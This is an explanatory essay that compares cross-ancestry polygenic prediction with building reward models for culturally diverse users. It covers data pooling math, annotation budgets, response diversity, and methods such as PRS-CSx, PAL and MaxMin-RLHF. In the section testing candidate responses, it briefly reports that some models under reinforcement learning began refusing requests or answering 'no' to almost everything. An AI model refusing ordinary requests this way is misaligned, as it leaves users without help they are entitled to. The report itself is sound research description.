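In *Transfer learning for genomic prediction in underrepresented populations*, Phloyphisut and McLean (2026) of Google varied the amounts of European data from the UK Biobank and Japanese data from Biobank Japan, which covers nearly 200,000 people. For each of eight traits, they picked variants using a genetic study of all the UK Biobank's European participants. They then estimated the variants' weights on about 100 mixtures of European and Japanese participants and tested every score on the same held-out group of Japanese people.

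When only about 5,000 Japanese participants were available, adding European data improved the predictions. For HDL cholesterol, this advantage ended at about 15,000 Japanese participants. Beyond that point, adding more than 5,000 Europeans gave worse predictions than using the Japanese data alone. The advantage also ended early for LDL cholesterol and blood glucose. For traits whose genetic effects are more similar in the two populations, such as body mass index, European data kept helping until the Japanese sample reached 25,000 to 40,000 or more.

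Even the scores trained only on Japanese participants used variants that the European study had picked. When Phloyphisut and McLean added Japanese data to the selection of variants, predictions for both kinds of cholesterol improved substantially. European data can therefore limit a score in two ways, by leaving out variants that matter in Japan and by giving the wrong weights to the ones it includes. A reward model has similar problems if its candidate responses leave out something people care about, or if they include it but annotators elsewhere determine how much it counts.

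### The break-even point

A short calculation shows why the advantage ends. Suppose that a company wants to estimate one number, such as how strongly people in the target population prefer shorter responses on average. The source population's average differs from the target's by b. If the source sample is so large that its random error is negligible, using it as the estimate gives a squared error of b². The average of n comparisons from the target population has an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of individual judgments. The two estimates break even when

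$$n = \frac{\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

If σ² is 1 and b² is 0.0005, the local estimate is better than the source estimate only with more than 2,000 comparisons.

The company can also combine the two. If it gives the source estimate a weight of w and the local one a weight of 1 − w, the expected squared error is w²b² + (1 − w)²σ²/n, which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2/n + b^2}$$

The best weight on the source is 0.67 with 1,000 local comparisons and 0.09 with 20,000. With the best weight, source data never increase the expected squared error, and with 20,000 local comparisons they still reduce it by about 9 percent.

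The harm comes from giving the source too much weight. Ordinary pooling counts every comparison equally, so if a company adds 100,000 source comparisons to 20,000 local ones, the source has a weight of 0.83. The expected squared error is then about seven times as large as with the local comparisons alone. *PAFO* (2026) describes the same tendency in reward models, where training on mixed data mostly teaches the model the majority group's preferences.

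The break-even point depends heavily on b. If 75 percent of the source population and 40 percent of the target population prefer the frank wedding note, the source is off by 0.35, and its squared error is 0.12. Asking two people in the target population gives an equally good estimate of the 40 percent, since 0.4 × 0.6/2 is also 0.12. If the populations differed by one percentage point, the break-even point would rise to 2,400 people. In genetics, b² is smaller for traits whose genetic effects are more similar across populations, so European data remain useful up to a larger target sample.

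These numbers apply to estimating one quantity, but a reward model or polygenic score estimates many at once. *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives a more general version for systems that learn to make a series of decisions. Pooling data improves its guarantee when the larger sample helps more than the differences between sources hurt.

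No reward-model study appears to have found such a crossover. To look for one, researchers would have to vary the number of local comparisons while testing on the same people, as the Google study did. Oh and colleagues used only one amount of data per country.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared training on a small panel with training on a large pool. The pool was the full PRISM training set, with 57,750 pairs of responses from 1,394 people. The panel, chosen to match the demographics of the US population, had 5,737 pairs from 145 people. Only 56 of those 145 were in PRISM's US sample, so the panel also mixed people from different countries. Because the two training sets differ in both size and makeup, it is hard to tell which of the two causes any difference in results.

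*PEBS* (2026) applies the idea behind the weighting formula to individual annotators. It starts with a reward model that was trained on pooled PRISM data and was 64 percent accurate for people outside the training set. It then adjusts the model's scores for each annotator by shrinkage, which relies more on the pooled estimate when the annotator has supplied little data.

### Dividing an annotation budget

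A company that can afford a fixed number of new comparisons also has to decide where to collect them. It could buy equal numbers in every country, buy in proportion to population, or concentrate on the country where the reward model is least accurate. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) shows that all three rules can waste money.

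Their main example is a program that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The program's performance in a country is the square root of the effective number of labeled images. A local image counts as 1, except in country 2, where it counts as 0.5. An image from another country counts as 0.3. Labels cost 2 units each in country 3 and 1 unit elsewhere, and the budget is 1,000 units.

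| Rule | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Always help the lowest | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

*Performance in an invented example by Cai and colleagues.*

To get the highest average, the company buys 500 images each from countries 1 and 4 and none from the others. Country 2 still does better than it would if the company bought equal numbers from every country, because 1,000 foreign images count as 300, while 200 local and 600 foreign ones count as 280. Country 3 does worse. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the company values each country's performance, and Cai and colleagues' method lets it set those weights. If country 4 counts 1.5 times as much as the others, the best plan is to buy 857 images there and 143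 in country 1.

In practice, nobody knows these curves in advance. Cai and colleagues propose buying data in small batches, each from the group where recent results suggest more data will add the most value. They prove that this is optimal if extra data bring diminishing returns and data from one group do not change how much another group gains from its own.

They also tested the method on simulated polygenic scores for a disease that was easier to predict in people of African ancestry. Always helping the group with the worse score put the whole budget into European-ancestry data, for almost no gain. The batch method came close to the best possible division of the budget for a wide range of priorities.

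The same waste could occur with reward models. Accuracy will be low in a country with a low agreement ceiling, however many annotators the company hires there, so a rule that always targets the country with the lowest accuracy could spend the budget on disagreement that no shared reward function can resolve. The deforestation example also assumes that foreign data always help, whereas in the Google study they eventually did harm.

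Another way to stretch a budget is to let a language model supply most of the labels. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a method for choosing which comparisons still need a person. A small language model reads a profile of someone and estimates the probability, p, that this person would prefer the first of two responses. Three larger models make their own estimates, which average μ. The expected squared error of the small model's label is then

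$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

If p and μ are both 0.9, s is 0.09. If μ is 0.6 instead, s rises to 0.33, and a human label becomes more valuable. The method also gives extra weight to groups the developer has prioritized and to people whose preferences the labels represent poorly. With one tested setting, someone whose labels have an average quality of 0.7 out of 1 gets about 2.5 times the weight of someone at 0.9.

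Ding, Gao and colleagues trained language models on the resulting mixtures of labels, using four collections of invented people from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America. True labels for 20 percent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. However, the "true" preferences were also synthetic. The researchers used real survey answers only to test how the method chooses labels.

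The method could also miss the people who most need to be asked. If all four language models wrongly give someone in Kerala a 90 percent chance of preferring the frank note, s is only 0.09 and the comparison looks safe to leave to AI. Such shared errors are plausible because the language models match survey answers less well in countries far from the United States.

Researchers also need human labels to find out where AI labels fail. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) simulated 10,000 items, 90 percent from a large group and 10 percent from a small one. Adapting the share of human labels to each group beat uniform sampling only when people labeled at least 20 percent of the items, because the method first had to use some of those labels to find where the AI made mistakes.

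### Preferences that no choice can reveal

Asking the right people is not enough if the responses they see are too similar. Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate responses are secular, nobody's choice among them can reveal this preference.

Genetic studies have the same limit. The information that a study of a given size provides about a variant is proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the allele's frequency. This is 0.5 for a frequency of 50 percent and about 0.002 for 0.1 percent, so the rarer allele requires about 250 times as many people for an equally precise estimate. If the allele is absent from the population studied, no sample is large enough to estimate its effect, which is why a drinking score built on European data misses the *ALDH2* allele that is common in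 East Asia.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often sets of four responses to the everyday prompts from their five-country survey included particular values. They drew each response independently from a language model, which is the usual method. Averaged over the models they tested, only 15 percent of sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30 percent contained one with survival values. Sampling words more randomly did not reliably raise these percentages.

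If draws are independent and equally likely to be traditional, a 15 percent chance of at least one traditional draw in four implies a chance of about 4 percent per draw, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. Reaching 60 percent would take about 22 draws, far more than an annotator could reasonably compare.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each response makes another of the same kind less likely. The method raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60 percent and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53 percent, even though the instruction named neither value. They later used it to collect the Community Alignment dataset.

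### Testing the new candidate responses

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the added variety helps a model learn, using 5,463 opening messages from PRISM for training and 608 for testing. They prepared three sets of candidate responses: independent draws from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original responses from 21 language models, and negatively correlated responses from Llama 3.3.

An AI judge based on GPT-4o then simulated annotators who each held a single value. For traditional values, for example, it compared the four responses in pairs and chose the one that seemed most traditional overall. It judged every pair in both orders and declared a tie if the results conflicted. On 120 comparisons the researchers had labeled by hand, it was 85.8 percent accurate for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78.3 percent accurate for survival versus self-expression.

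The researchers tried four ways of teaching each value to two Llama models: putting ten chosen responses in the prompt, training the model to imitate the chosen responses, training it directly on the comparisons, and using reinforcement learning with the judge supplying the reward. The judge then compared each tuned model's responses with the original model's, so a win rate of 50 percent means no change.

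| Value | Llama 3.3, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | Llama 3.3, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

*Win rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after direct training on comparisons, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Negatively correlated responses gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model. The exception was a small model with ten examples of survival-oriented responses in its prompt. Adding 20 more language models helped much less than changing how one model wrote its responses. The models still learned something about survival values from the original PRISM responses, with win rates of 60 to 65 percent for the three methods that involved training.

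Direct training on comparisons gives the fairest test of the three sets of responses, because the researchers used the same penalty for drifting from the starting model with each set. In reinforcement learning, they often had to use a stronger penalty with the independent draws, since some models had begun refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything. The stronger penalty could itself have limited what those models learned.

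Using one judge for both labeling and testing makes sense for comparing sets of responses, since its mistakes affect all of them. But the win rates then measure how well a model learned the judge's idea of traditional values. People with traditional values might find the responses exaggerated or patronizing. The experiment also used language models, not reward models, although a reward model trained on the same comparisons would face the same lack of variety.

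Negatively correlated sampling left 40 percent of sets without a traditional response, and it can offer only values that the language model generates. It also changes which responses are compared with one another, and this can alter the ranking that a reward model learns from a divided population.

### Asking native raters

For CARE, Guo and colleagues recruited native speakers to rate nine language models' responses about the speakers' own cultures, using a scale from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The dataset has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and 31,700 responses. Many of the questions came from existing datasets. To find customs that locals take for granted, the researchers also had native speakers search social media for accounts of culture shock. One question from this search asks whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or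 when the trailers do.

Guo and colleagues trained four small language models on pairs of the best and worst responses to each question, and had GPT-4o grade their answers to 150 new questions per culture. Llama improved most, from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10 on Chinese questions. Gemma's score rose from 5.3 to 5.8 on Arabic questions. Mistral started with the lowest average scores in all three languages and barely improved in Chinese or Japanese, perhaps because a model that doesn't know a custom can't learn much from being told which of two answers about it is better.

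CARE also beat general preference datasets in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The paper emphasizes that the general datasets were 3 to 17 times as large, but only some of the Arabic and Japanese ones were. In Chinese, none had more than about 1.3 times as many pairs as CARE had training questions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of native raters, because CARE's training questions covered the same subjects as the test. Having foreigners rate the same responses would show how much the native raters contributed.

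The raters agreed unusually well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the original and additional raters' scores in each culture. That would imply an agreement ceiling of about 90 percent in the three-factor model. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out highly controversial topics, so most questions had answers that people in the culture broadly accept. CARE is therefore better suited to teaching a model about customs than to finding out whether people want a frank note or an apologetic one.

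Treating its ratings as a whole population's preferences would also be risky. Two people supplied the main Chinese ratings, two the Arabic and five the Japanese. The Chinese and Arabic raters were university students, and the Japanese raters had degrees and experience abroad. Being local didn't guarantee knowledge either, since native speakers knew the answers to only 63 percent of the Japanese questions without looking them up.

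### Turning surveys into comparisons

*PLURAL* avoids recruiting annotators by starting from the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. It selects 100 people from each of 20 countries to match that country's mix of age, sex and education. It keeps only questions about what people should do or value, such as how to balance family and leisure.

Language models then turned each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one response that fit the person's answers and another that took a plausible opposing view. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, all in English. The comparisons preserved much of the difference between countries. A simple classifier could use them to identify which of five countries a person came from 78 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent using the original answers and 20 percent by guessing.

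The researchers trained a separate Llama model on the comparisons for each of five countries. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of nine cultural dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy and planning for the future. An AI judge scored each model's responses on these dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with the country's GLOBE scores. Training reduced the average error by 15.7 percent (Japan) to 27.7 percent (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3 percent.

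Most of the gain seems to come from the survey answers. In a separate test for India, the researchers generated the same number of comparisons from invented personas instead of survey respondents. Those comparisons reduced the error by 7.0 percent, while *PLURAL*'s reduced it by 18.1 percent.

GLOBE's scores come from middle managers, who may differ from the rest of their country. The researchers also used human evaluators as a check, but asked them which response was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, not which one they preferred, so the 72 percent in India measures how typical the responses seemed. The researchers also chose the 36 dilemmas on which the models' automated scores differed most, so the difference between the models would probably be smaller in ordinary conversations. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, *PLURAL*'s model won 62 percent of the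 time in India and 52 percent in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant.

The half a million comparisons also come from only 100 respondents per country, with about 250 comparisons each. In the break-even formula, n for each country would be much closer to 100 than to 25,000, because generating more comparisons from one person's answers doesn't show what anyone else thinks.

The preferred responses are also language models' guesses, based on the survey answers. Someone who tells an interviewer that religion is very important may still want a secular reply when asking for help with a spreadsheet or a wedding toast. A reward model trained on data from *PLURAL* might therefore predict larger cultural differences than users show on everyday prompts.

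The trained models, on the other hand, differed too little from one another. Their GLOBE profiles kept only about 18 percent of the variation between the real countries' profiles. Training the models to imitate the preferred responses, instead of training them on comparisons, raised this to 30 percent, so training on comparisons was removing differences present in the data.

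## Corrections through the model: shared and local preferences

When a company pools preference comparisons, a thousand from Japan have little influence beside a hundred thousand from the United States. The company can instead estimate each population's preferences separately, using each estimate to improve the others. Geneticists have estimated genetic effects this way for several years and have measured the gains.

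### Two ways to share genetic evidence

PRS-CSx, described by Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Polygenic Prediction in Ancestrally Diverse Populations*, combines the results of genetic studies from several populations. It also needs a reference sample from each population that shows how variants are linked there. It starts by assuming that the effect of variant j in population k follows a bell curve around zero:

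$$\beta_{jk} \sim N\!\left(0,\; \frac{\sigma_k^2}{N_k}\,\psi_j\right)$$

N_k is the size of the study in population k, and σ_k² is the trait variance that the variants don't explain. The important term, ψ_j, has the same value in every population. A small ψ_j pulls the variant's estimated effect toward zero in all of them, and a large one leaves it almost unchanged.

For a variant that isn't linked to any other, PRS-CSx keeps a fraction ψ/(1 + ψ) of the estimated effect. Suppose a small Japanese study estimates an effect of 0.03 in standardized units. If the evidence for the variant is weak everywhere and ψ is 0.25, the method keeps 20 percent of the estimate, or 0.006. If a large European study finds a clear effect and raises ψ to 4, it keeps 80 percent, or 0.024. The European data increase how much of the Japanese estimate is kept, but they don't replace it. PRS-CSx then builds a score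 from each population's effects and weights the scores using a separate group of people from the target population.

BridgePRS shares the sizes of the effects instead. In Hoggart, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *BridgePRS leverages shared genetic effects across ancestries*, the method first estimates effects in a large source population and then updates them with a smaller study of the target population. For a single variant, the update amounts to

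$$\beta_{\text{updated}} = w\,\beta_{\text{source}} + (1-w)\,\beta_{\text{local}}$$

which has the same form as the weighted average in the pooling calculation. If the source estimate is 0.5 centimeters per copy, the local estimate is 0.3 and w is 0.75, the result is 0.45. BridgePRS tries ten settings for the source's influence and uses data from the target population to combine the resulting scores. It also builds a score from the target data alone, which can pick up variants that are too rare in the source population to study.

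### What the genetic methods gain

Ruan and colleagues tested PRS-CSx on 33 body measurements and blood traits, using studies of at least 314,000 Europeans and 71,000 Japanese people per trait.

| Ancestry of the target population | Gain over European data alone | Gain over combining separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| European | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| East Asian | 32.9% | 8.3% |
| African | 16.9% | 7.1% |

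*Median increase in R² from PRS-CSx, from Ruan and colleagues. All three comparisons use an earlier single-population version of the method as the baseline.*

The last column isolates the benefit of sharing ψ, because the separate scores use the same European and Japanese data. Most of the gain for people of East Asian ancestry therefore comes from having Japanese data rather than from sharing ψ. Prediction accuracy for Europeans did not fall, since each target population gets its own weights.

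Ruan and colleagues tuned the score for African ancestry on people of that ancestry, but estimated its genetic effects only from the European and Japanese studies. For 14 of the traits, they added a study of 11,000 to 50,000 people, mostly African American and Hispanic or Latino, which raised median R² by a further 28.1 percent. Even so, a score that began with a relative accuracy of 24 percent would reach only about 36 percent after both gains.

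BridgePRS did better than PRS-CSx for African ancestry. In a New York biobank that had supplied none of the training data, its median R² across nine traits was 0.044, compared with 0.027 for PRS-CSx. The two methods did not differ significantly for South Asian or East Asian ancestry. Hoggart and colleagues conclude that BridgePRS is more useful when the target study is small and linkage differs greatly between the target and source populations, and they recommend trying both methods.

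Newer comparisons don't establish a single best method. Oselu and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark in which a multi-population version of another program, LDpred2, outperformed PRS-CSx. In *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction*, PRS-CSx was among the two best of seven methods for height and body mass index in South Asian participants, but the sample of 6,179 participants of African ancestry was too small to identify the best method. *An Integrative Polygenic and Epigenetic Risk Score for Overweight-related Hypertension* compared ten methods in a Chinese cohort. PRS-CSx and PROSPER, the method closest to it in performance, ranked in a different order in two groups of about 1,000 people each.

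The Chinese study set aside another 2,030 people just for tuning the scores. To combine a shared reward with local preferences, a company would similarly need local comparisons for training, a second set for choosing the balance between the two, and a third for testing.

### A shared reward with local adjustments

The simplest equivalent for reward models gives each group g a shared reward plus a local adjustment:

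$$r_g(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + \delta_g(x,y)$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. Training minimizes the usual penalty plus a charge for large adjustments:

$$\sum_g \sum_{\text{comparisons in } g} -\log P_g(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_g \lVert \delta_g \rVert^2$$

A very large λ forces every group to use the same reward, and a λ of zero lets each group's comparisons determine its reward independently.

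For the two replies to the cousin's wedding invitation, the shared model scores the frank note 1.1 higher than the apologetic one, but only 40 percent of the target population prefers the frank note. Suppose λ is 1 and the penalty is the square of the change in this gap. If ten local people compare the notes and four choose the frank one, training lowers the gap to about 0.27, so the frank note still scores higher. If 100 people compare them and 40 choose the frank one, the gap falls to about −0.29, and the apologetic note scores higher. With more data, the gap approaches the correct value of −0.4.

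Oh and colleagues used a looser version of this idea in their seven-country experiment. They started each country's model from a general one, but didn't test whether local gains reduced accuracy elsewhere.

### Prototypes and hidden variables

Several methods avoid fixed groups by learning how individuals differ. *PAL* (2024) describes each user as a mixture of a few prototypes, p₁ to p_K, which all users share:

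$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1$$

The point a_i represents the user's ideal response. A neural network, f, converts responses and ideal points into positions in the same space, and a response scores higher the closer it is to the user's ideal:

$$r_i(y) = -\lVert f(y) - f(a_i) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and the users' weights so that chosen responses end up closer to the user's ideal point than rejected ones. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) used a version that replaces distance with a dot product, which is larger when the response and the ideal point lie in the same direction.

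LoRe, a method from 2025, mixes reward functions directly:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_k w_{ik} R_k(x,y)$$

Suppose one basic reward function favors the frank note by 2 and another favors the apologetic note by 2. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 favors the frank note by 0.8, which gives a 69 percent chance of choosing it. A new user has only a few weights to estimate, so a handful of choices can be enough. Two people in Kerala can have different weights, and one of them can have the same weights as someone in Ohio.

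PAL places every user's ideal point between its prototypes, so the prototypes still limit which preferences it can represent. If none of them favors religious replies to someone who is grieving, a mixture of them is unlikely to represent a user who prefers such replies. Similarly, a polygenic score built from European data is unlikely to capture the effect of an allele that is absent from Europe.

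Variational preference learning (VPL), from 2024, replaces the mixture with a hidden variable, z, which a neural network infers from a user's past choices, h. Training maximizes

$$\underset{z \sim q(z \mid h)}{\text{average}} \sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid z) \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid h)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

The first part rewards values of z that predict the user's choices. The second keeps the inferred distribution, q, close to the general distribution, p, unless the choices justify a difference. VPL's language-model experiments used simulated users. The tests of PAL and LoRe included choices by real annotators, but they measured how well the models fit individual users, not how accurate a model trained in one country is in another.

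### Training for the worst-served group

The methods above give different people different rewards. If everyone must share one, a company can still decide whose errors matter most. Let L_g be the average training penalty for group g and s_g the group's share of the data. Ordinary training minimizes the average penalty, and worst-case training minimizes the largest:

$$\text{average case: } \min_r \sum_g s_g L_g(r) \qquad\quad \text{worst case: } \min_r \max_g L_g(r)$$

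Group robust preference optimization, from 2024, does the second by repeatedly giving more weight to groups with high penalties. MaxMin-RLHF, from the same year, learns several reward functions and then trains the chatbot to raise the lowest group's expected reward:

$$\max_\pi \min_g\; \underset{y \sim \pi}{\text{average}}\; r_g(x,y) \;-\; \beta D_{KL}$$

where π is the chatbot's probability of giving each response.

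To see how the two goals differ, suppose 80 percent of the comparisons come from a population where 75 percent of people prefer the frank note, and the rest come from a population where 40 percent do.

| Training | Predicted share choosing the frank note | Score gap | Penalty, first population | Penalty, second population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | 68% | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Worst case | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

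Average-case training gives the frank note a higher score. Worst-case training gives both notes the same score, which helps the second population but hurts the first.

Worst-case training can do more harm than good when one population disagrees internally. That population's penalty can be high simply because the disagreement limits how accurate any ranking can be. If the second population were split evenly, worst-case training would still produce a tie. The first population would lose a ranking that suited 75 percent of its members, and the second would gain no pairwise accuracy, because any ranking of the two notes is right for half of its people.

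A better target is the excess penalty, the amount by which a group's penalty exceeds the lowest penalty any shared reward could give that group. In the evenly split case, minimizing the larger of the two groups' excesses gives a predicted share of about 63 percent, so the frank note still scores higher. Researchers can calculate the excess only if several people in each group judge the same pairs.

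The original MaxMin-RLHF experiments used simulated groups. The tests of group robust preference optimization used GlobalOpinionQA, whose survey answers come from real people but are not choices between chatbot responses.

### Teaching a judge to state cultural criteria

Think-as-Locals, the training method that Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed alongside CARB, changes how a text judge reaches its verdict. The judge first writes criteria suited to the culture in question and then picks a response. Reinforcement learning gives it +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A second reward measures how much the written criteria help:

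$$\log P(\text{correct verdict} \mid \text{criteria}) - \log P(\text{correct verdict} \mid \text{no criteria})$$

If writing the criteria raises the probability of the correct verdict from 50 to 80 percent, this difference is 0.47.

| Model, all with 7 billion parameters | CARB | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62.6% | 77.1% |
| RM-R1, retrained on the same data | 75.5% | 79.2% |
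| Think-as-Locals | 78.8% | 80.4% |

*Accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues.*

The cultural gain did not reduce general accuracy. But RM-R1, an existing method for training judges to reason, achieved about four-fifths of the gain on CARB when retrained on the same data. The training data therefore seem to matter more than the new reward. After training, changes to a response's cultural content affected the judge more than changes to its surface, which suggests that it relied less on proxy features.

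Neither benchmark's labels come from the choices of ordinary users in these cultures, so a 16-point gain on CARB doesn't establish any improvement in predicting those users' preferences.

### Training on unstated norms

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained for situations where a custom matters but the prompt doesn't mention it. In one, colleagues in Germany give a departing worker a gift. The preferred response is to open it in front of them. Thanking everyone warmly and opening it later is equally polite but goes against the custom.

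The researchers collected 1,629 norms from existing datasets and had language models write situations around them. One model tried to answer each question without seeing the norm, and another checked that the situation pointed to the norm without giving it away. This produced 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures, and 222 of those questions became a test called NormCompass. An automatic evaluator that could see the norm scored candidate responses, and the researchers turned the scores into comparisons for ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

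Choosing among 16 responses, the 4-billion-parameter CRISP model picked ones that averaged 3.92 out of 5 on NormCompass, compared with 3.60 for random picks and 3.83 for the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. These margins are small, and the test relies on the same kind of automatic scoring as the training data. But the evaluator's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, slightly above the 0.71 between human raters.

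A separate benchmark, CultureForest, provides better evidence. CRISP's picks scored 60.2 on it, compared with 56.9 for random picks, while all seven general reward models did worse than random. The general models could often tell an appropriate response from a vague one, but had more trouble telling it from a polite response that broke the norm.

Language models trained on CRISP's scores also improved. Their answers got much better when the original model had missed the norm, but worse when it had already identified the norm clearly. A second reward for identifying the norm reduced this decline. Yuan and colleagues tested the models only on cultural tasks, so their results don't show whether training on norms made the models worse at other tasks.

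### Images judged by local raters

*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) trains an image scorer on the CulturalFrames ratings, which come from people in the target countries. The model receives a fixed instruction to consider family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. An added component feeds early visual features directly into the final score, since small details such as utensils are easier to recover from those features.

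The model picked the higher-rated image in 83.5 percent of pairs, compared with 76.8 percent for VQAScore, the best existing scorer tested. The test split contains only about 500 pairs, and Chang and Chen removed the roughly 9 percent of pairs with the closest ratings. They acknowledge that the other scorers weren't tuned for this selection.

Removing the cultural instruction lowered accuracy to 74.7 percent. But the model had been trained with the instruction, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. The results combine all ten countries, so they can't show whether improving scores in Iran, for example, lowered them in Canada. The researchers also didn't test whether the model still judges ordinary images well.

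### Country, community or individual

A model that changes its answers by country can turn a statistical difference into a stereotype. If 40 percent of people in a country prefer the frank note, a country-specific model will rank the apologetic note first for them too. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their reward models to make assumptions about a person's behavior based solely on cultural identity.

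Geneticists have a similar problem with ancestry labels. Ruan and colleagues note that assigned ancestry may conflict with how patients describe themselves. They offer a version of PRS-CSx that applies the same score to everyone, though they expect it to be less accurate than separate scores. Oselu and colleagues describe DiscoDivas, which combines scores according to a person's genetic distance from several reference groups, so no one has to be assigned to a single group.

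In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) propose communities as a middle level between one reward for everyone and one for each person. They argue that individuals usually supply too little data and that a separate model for each person costs too much. Their benchmark has 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. In one task, a language model reads a description of a community and predicts which of about four comments its members liked most.

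The best of 17 models was right 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Accuracy was lower for small communities, and models did better when given actual conversations than when given a summary or basic facts about the group. The labels come from real votes, but Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against. A score of 5 could mean 10 for and 5 against, or 100 for and 95 against, so the researchers had to estimate the split. The votes also don't show where the voters live.

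Lin and Wei also trained a model on community preferences and found that it predicted individuals' survey answers better than a model that was only given their demographic details. The comparison favors the community model because only that model received extra training. The result also doesn't show that knowing someone's communities is more useful than knowing that person's own choices.

Those choices can quickly outweigh a country label. Suppose every country has two types of people, one choosing frank replies 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The types are mixed so that 75 percent of all choices favor frank replies in the first country and 40 percent do in the second. Before seeing any of a user's choices, a model should predict a frank choice at the average rate for the user's country. After the user has chosen the frank reply three times in a row, the predicted chance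 of a fourth is 80 percent in the first country and 78 percent in the second.

Knowing a user's country is therefore most useful when the user is new, and a model can treat it as a starting guess that the user's choices soon correct. Real preferences are less consistent across topics, though, and three choices about wedding invitations may reveal little about how someone wants to discuss religion or illness. A company would need to test how many choices are enough to learn a user's preferences for each kind of request.

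The country where a situation takes place can differ from the country a user comes from. Someone who has just moved from Brazil to Germany may need to know the German custom for opening a farewell gift, whatever tone they prefer in a reply.

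## Where the comparison with genetics breaks down

Sharing evidence between populations works well in genetics because the causes of many traits have similar effects everywhere. Reward models differ from polygenic scores in this and several other ways. Some of these differences make the genetic comparison overstate the loss of accuracy, and others make it understate the loss.

### When people want different things

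Hu and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.98 between genetic effects on physical traits across ancestries, which suggests that the effects are nearly the same. If so, much of the lost accuracy comes from outdated weights and from using variants that stand in for the causal ones. A geneticist who knew the causal variants could recover much of that accuracy with one score for everyone.

In the three-factor model, the corresponding quantity is ρ, the correlation between two populations' shared preferences, and it need not be close to 1. If most people in one country want a frank note and most people in another want an apologetic one, no single score will suit both countries, even with perfect estimates of their preferences.

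A short calculation gives the cost of a compromise. Suppose two populations have equal agreement ceilings, and a reward model scores responses by the average of their two shared utilities. Compared with a perfect model for one population alone, it keeps this fraction of R²:

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

If the ceiling is 75 percent and ρ is 0.8, the compromise is 73 percent accurate in both populations. Its accuracy is 67 percent if ρ is 0, and about 62 percent if ρ is −0.5. Moderate disagreement therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, as long as the two populations count equally. In ordinary training they usually don't, because a group's influence grows with its share of the data, as *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out.

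Anyone who used genetic correlations as a guide to ρ would probably underestimate the loss and would certainly overestimate how much of it better data could recover. The size of the mistake depends on the prompts.

### What a preference label measures

Unlike a height measurement, a preference label depends on how the question is worded and translated and on how people use the answer scale. Some apparent disagreement between populations may therefore come from the measurement.

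Survey researchers call the property they need measurement invariance: people with the same opinion should give the same answer, on average, whichever group they belong to. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, describe the answer of person i in group j as

$$y_{ij} = \nu_j + \lambda_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where f is the person's real opinion and ε is random error. The group's starting point on the scale is ν, and λ is how much its answers move when opinions do.

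Suppose people rate a response's helpfulness from 0 to 100, and ν is 60 in one country and 75 in another, while λ is 10 in both. People who like the response equally, with an f of 1, will rate it 70 in the first country and 85 in the second. A researcher who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that people in the second country liked it more. If λ were 5 in the second country, the gap between a good response and a bad one would also look half as large there.

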